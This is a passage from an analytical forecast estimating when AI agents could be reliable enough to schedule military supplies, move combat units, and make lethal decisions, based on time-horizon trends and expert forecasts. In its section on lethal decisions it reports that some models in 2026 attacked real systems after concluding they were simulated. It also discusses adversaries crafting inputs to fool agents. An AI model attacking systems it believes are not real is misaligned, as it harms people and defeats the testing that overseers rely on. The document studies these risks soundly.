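Very long time horizons might matter less than they seem to. Cotra argues that most human projects lasting months consist of shorter tasks that different people can do separately. If so, an agent that can consistently do two-week tasks might make progress on a project of any size by dividing it among copies of itself. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months.

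But dividing the work among agents raises the horizon without making each piece more dependable. In the screening case, one agent could plan the supplies and another the attack, and both could do their jobs well without noticing that the attack had lost its screen.

### A penalty for messy work

Military decisions are messier than METR's software tasks, so the dates above are probably too early. One way to adjust them is to divide the time horizons by the gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work, which was 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. Either gap is a little over five doublings, which delays the dates by 18 or 19 months at the central pace and about three years at the seven-month pace.

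That adjustment assumes the gap stays the same size. Faisal reports that Naam found the gap between real-world capability and the *AI 2027* scenario has roughly tripled since June. If a gap like that keeps growing, adding a fixed number of months won't account for it.

A simpler estimate starts from OpenAI's 50% horizon on real work. If that horizon keeps doubling about every five months, the two curves imply that agents would reach 99% reliability on eight-hour tasks during 2030 and 99.9% between mid-2031 and August 2032. These dates are two to three years later than those for software tasks at the central pace.

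OpenAI's figures could make agents look better or worse than they are, for the reasons given earlier. The strongest reason to doubt these dates is that the implied 80% horizon hardly grew between March and October. If that continued, agents would keep getting better at hard tasks without becoming reliable on easy ones, and METR's expectation of similar trends at every reliability level would be wrong.

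Even this adjustment leaves out the enemy. OpenAI's researchers aren't trying to deceive their own agents.

### What forecasters expect

No public expert survey or prediction market appears to cover when AI agents will be reliable enough to make mission-level decisions alone. Published expectations about military agents come mostly from people arguing for or against them, and few include a date that could be proved wrong.

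Some advocates, including Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, expect agents to reshape command soon. Scale AI, which sells such agents, makes a similar case, but even it recommends that people keep approving operational tasking in the near term. Under that arrangement, a headquarters could change a great deal without agents fully taking over any decision, so someone could share this optimism and still expect full delegation to come late.

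Davidovic thinks using some of these agents in lethal decisions cannot be justified, however accurate they become. On that view, no level of reliability would be enough, and the forecast for using them in lethal decisions is "never". Anthropic's Dario Amodei objects that frontier models are not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. His objection is easier to test, but he did not say when they might be reliable enough.

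Forecasters of AI in general give dates, and these have become very early. In November, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. By this they roughly mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

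Their simpler methods extend different trends and give mostly similar dates. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The methods are less independent than they look, because several use data from the same company during the same unusual year.

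Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress could matter so much. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so on a simple economic model their labour has to speed up by the square of the speedup in methods. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speedup, Cotra estimates that their labour has to speed up by a factor of four to nine.

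Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra writes that if the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Each step in that argument is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on all of them. The squaring comes from an assumption that labour and computing power matter about equally, and Lifland and colleagues warn that staff may overestimate their own speedup. The agreement between ten and 12 is therefore encouraging but weak evidence.

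These forecasts are also more aggressive than the trend in time horizons. At a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would be about 525 hours at the end of 2027, and the 99% horizon would be between two and eight hours. Those horizons would be far too short to automate all white-collar work, so the forecasters are assuming that progress will speed up.

If AI could do all white-collar work, it could do most of what a planning staff does, including much of the judgement that agents now lack. This possibility is the strongest reason for the ranges to start as early as they do. But a company can use AI researchers that fail one time in five, because a failed experiment wastes some computing time and the failure is visible in the results. AI could therefore replace researchers before it could move a screening unit correctly 998 times out of 1,000.

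For example, an earlier forecast, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), estimated when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Its model used the 80% horizon, and Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon from three years to one. An agent that reached it could be very valuable while still failing a fifth of tasks of that length.

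### How good is their record?

General AI forecasters have made large errors in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, overestimated the pace of progress in its first year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July, more data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%. They also expected that, without counting any help from AI, progress would be held back by slower growth in computing power and the number of researchers.

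The same forecasters may then have underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2026, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, the speedup they now infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Their model may have been badly wrong, or METR's estimate may be too high, since outsiders can't check most of its evidence.

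Their dates have moved quickly as a result. Between the start of the year and April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI replacing software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he and Lifland had cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo and colleagues had announced that they would revise in both directions, which is good practice. But a forecast that can shift by more than a year in one quarter shouldn't have much influence on decisions that take an army ten years to carry out.

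Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a useful test because they use METR's own measure. Simply extending the trend since 2019 would have given somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of the year. In January, Cotra raised this to 24 hours because the trend seemed to be speeding up.

Cotra revised the forecast within weeks. The February result for Claude Opus 4.6 was only half of Cotra's median, but ten months remained, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still struggle with 24-hour tasks in December. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours.

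The November horizon of about 40 hours is well below the March guess. At the current pace, it would reach about 52 hours at the end of December. The January forecast was too low, but the March guess seems to have been too high by a larger margin. Neither result is certain, because METR changed its tasks in November and its estimates of the longest horizons have wide uncertainty intervals.

Military schedules also slip. Agent Network missed its demonstration deadline, and the replacement for the US target database is overdue. Forecasts based on AI companies' progress can therefore be right about the models but too early for anything that depends on military data and testing.

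### Ranges for different decisions

The table shows when each trend reaches the required reliability, followed by a range that also allows for the problems the trends leave out. The calculation assumes that a truck schedule takes a person two hours and the other decisions take eight. Each range has roughly a two-in-three chance of containing the date when an agent is technically ready. The ranges are judgements, and someone who gives more weight to a speedup in AI research could reasonably choose earlier ones.

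| Decision | Trend on software tasks | Trend in OpenAI's real work | Range for readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reschedule supply trucks, fully delegated | July to December 2026 | 2028 | 2027–2029 |
| Move combat units, with a person approving each move | 2027–2028 | 2029–2030 | 2028–2032 |
| Move combat units, fully delegated | 2028–2029 | 2031–2032 | 2029–2036 |
| Make lethal mission-level decisions, fully delegated | 2029 | 2031–2032 | 2030–2040, or never |

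**Scheduling supply trucks** is the easiest case because programs can check much of the schedule, officers soon notice late trucks, and a mistake rarely does lasting harm. A few dozen successful trials would be enough to show readiness. The main risk to the estimated range is poor data, because even a capable agent will produce bad schedules if units keep their fuel and vehicle records in separate spreadsheets. An army could start using such agents within a year or two of their becoming ready, since nobody has to change a weapons policy first.

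The dates for **combat moves with approval** assume that officers have time to check each order properly and catch 90% of errors. The agent then needs only 98% reliability to keep serious errors below 0.2%. If officers have only 30 seconds and catch 20%, the agent needs 99.75%, almost as much as under full delegation. An army that speeds up its planning without adding officers could therefore delay readiness by several years, even as its agents improve. It may well adopt these systems early anyway, because adoption seems like a small step when a person approves each order.

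**Combat moves without approval.** This range is the answer to the opening question, about an agent that reassigns combat units within a commander's stated intent. The early end requires progress on judgement to catch up with progress on software. For the late end, a seven-month doubling time and a real-work penalty as large as today's give 2034, and trials against opponents who try to deceive the agent add two years.

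About 1,500 error-free trials are hard to complete if testers have to start again with each new model. Faster progress in AI could even make it take longer to show that an agent is ready, unless armies keep one model in service long enough to test it. Adoption is harder to predict than readiness, because a war or a rival's use of agents could bring it forward by years.

**Lethal decisions.** The trends reach 99.9% only slightly later than 99.8%, so on the trends alone, agents would be reliable enough for strikes soon after they were reliable enough for combat moves. The range for strikes is later and wider because an enemy can search for inputs that fool the agent, and because no feasible trial could show that the rarest disasters are unlikely enough. In 2026, some models also attacked real systems after concluding that the systems were simulated, and it is unclear how soon developers can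 prevent that.

If military agents' time horizons were a hundredth as long as those for software and doubled every seven months, the agents would reach 99.9% reliability in 2036, without allowing for deception. Most of the remaining probability for this class is that it gets there after 2040 or never, partly because Davidovic's objection could be right. Governments could still delegate such decisions much earlier, or refuse to delegate them even to an agent that had passed every test.

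### Signs that would move the ranges

A longer 50% horizon would be only weak evidence about the decisions at the bottom of the table, since the horizon could lengthen while agents remained erratic on shorter tasks. A measured 99% horizon, even for a narrow set of tasks, would be much more informative because it would replace the curves that all these dates depend on. Repeated results on work that people actually delegate would also be much more informative. If OpenAI's real-work horizon keeps doubling every five months, its agents should complete about 60% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October 2027, up from 35% a year earlier.

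AI agents' judgement is also worth watching. It would be a real change if METR's staff chose to use an evaluation designed by an AI. For military planning, the most useful sign would be a trial that tests an agent against an experienced staff, with results published by someone who doesn't sell the software.

The dates in the table are checkpoints, and a sign that appears earlier would count for more.

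| Check by | Sign | How it would move the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | OpenAI's agents complete 60% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided | Near 80%, all ranges move earlier; below 45%, all move later |
| End of 2027 | METR's 50% horizon passes 200 hours | If it doesn't, growth has slowed and all ranges move about a year later |
| End of 2027 | An AI company prefers AI researchers alone to its best human team | All ranges move earlier, the bottom two by the most |
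| End of 2027 | METR's staff use an evaluation that an AI system designed | Both ranges for combat moves shift earlier |
| Mid-2028 | Someone publishes a measured 99% horizon for tasks of an hour or more | Well above the curves, all ranges move earlier; well below, later |
| End of 2028 | An agent schedules a brigade's supplies for months, with published error rates | Success confirms the range for trucks; no such trial moves it later |
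| End of 2028 | Officers working at normal speed catch 90% of planted errors | If they catch far fewer, the range for approved moves shifts towards the one for full delegation |
| End of 2029 | Two successive generations of models stay within their limits when they believe the systems are real | Repeated violations move the bottom two ranges later |
| End of 2030 | An agent matches an AI-advised staff in a multi-day trial against human opponents | Success moves the range for fully delegated combat moves earlier; failure moves it later |
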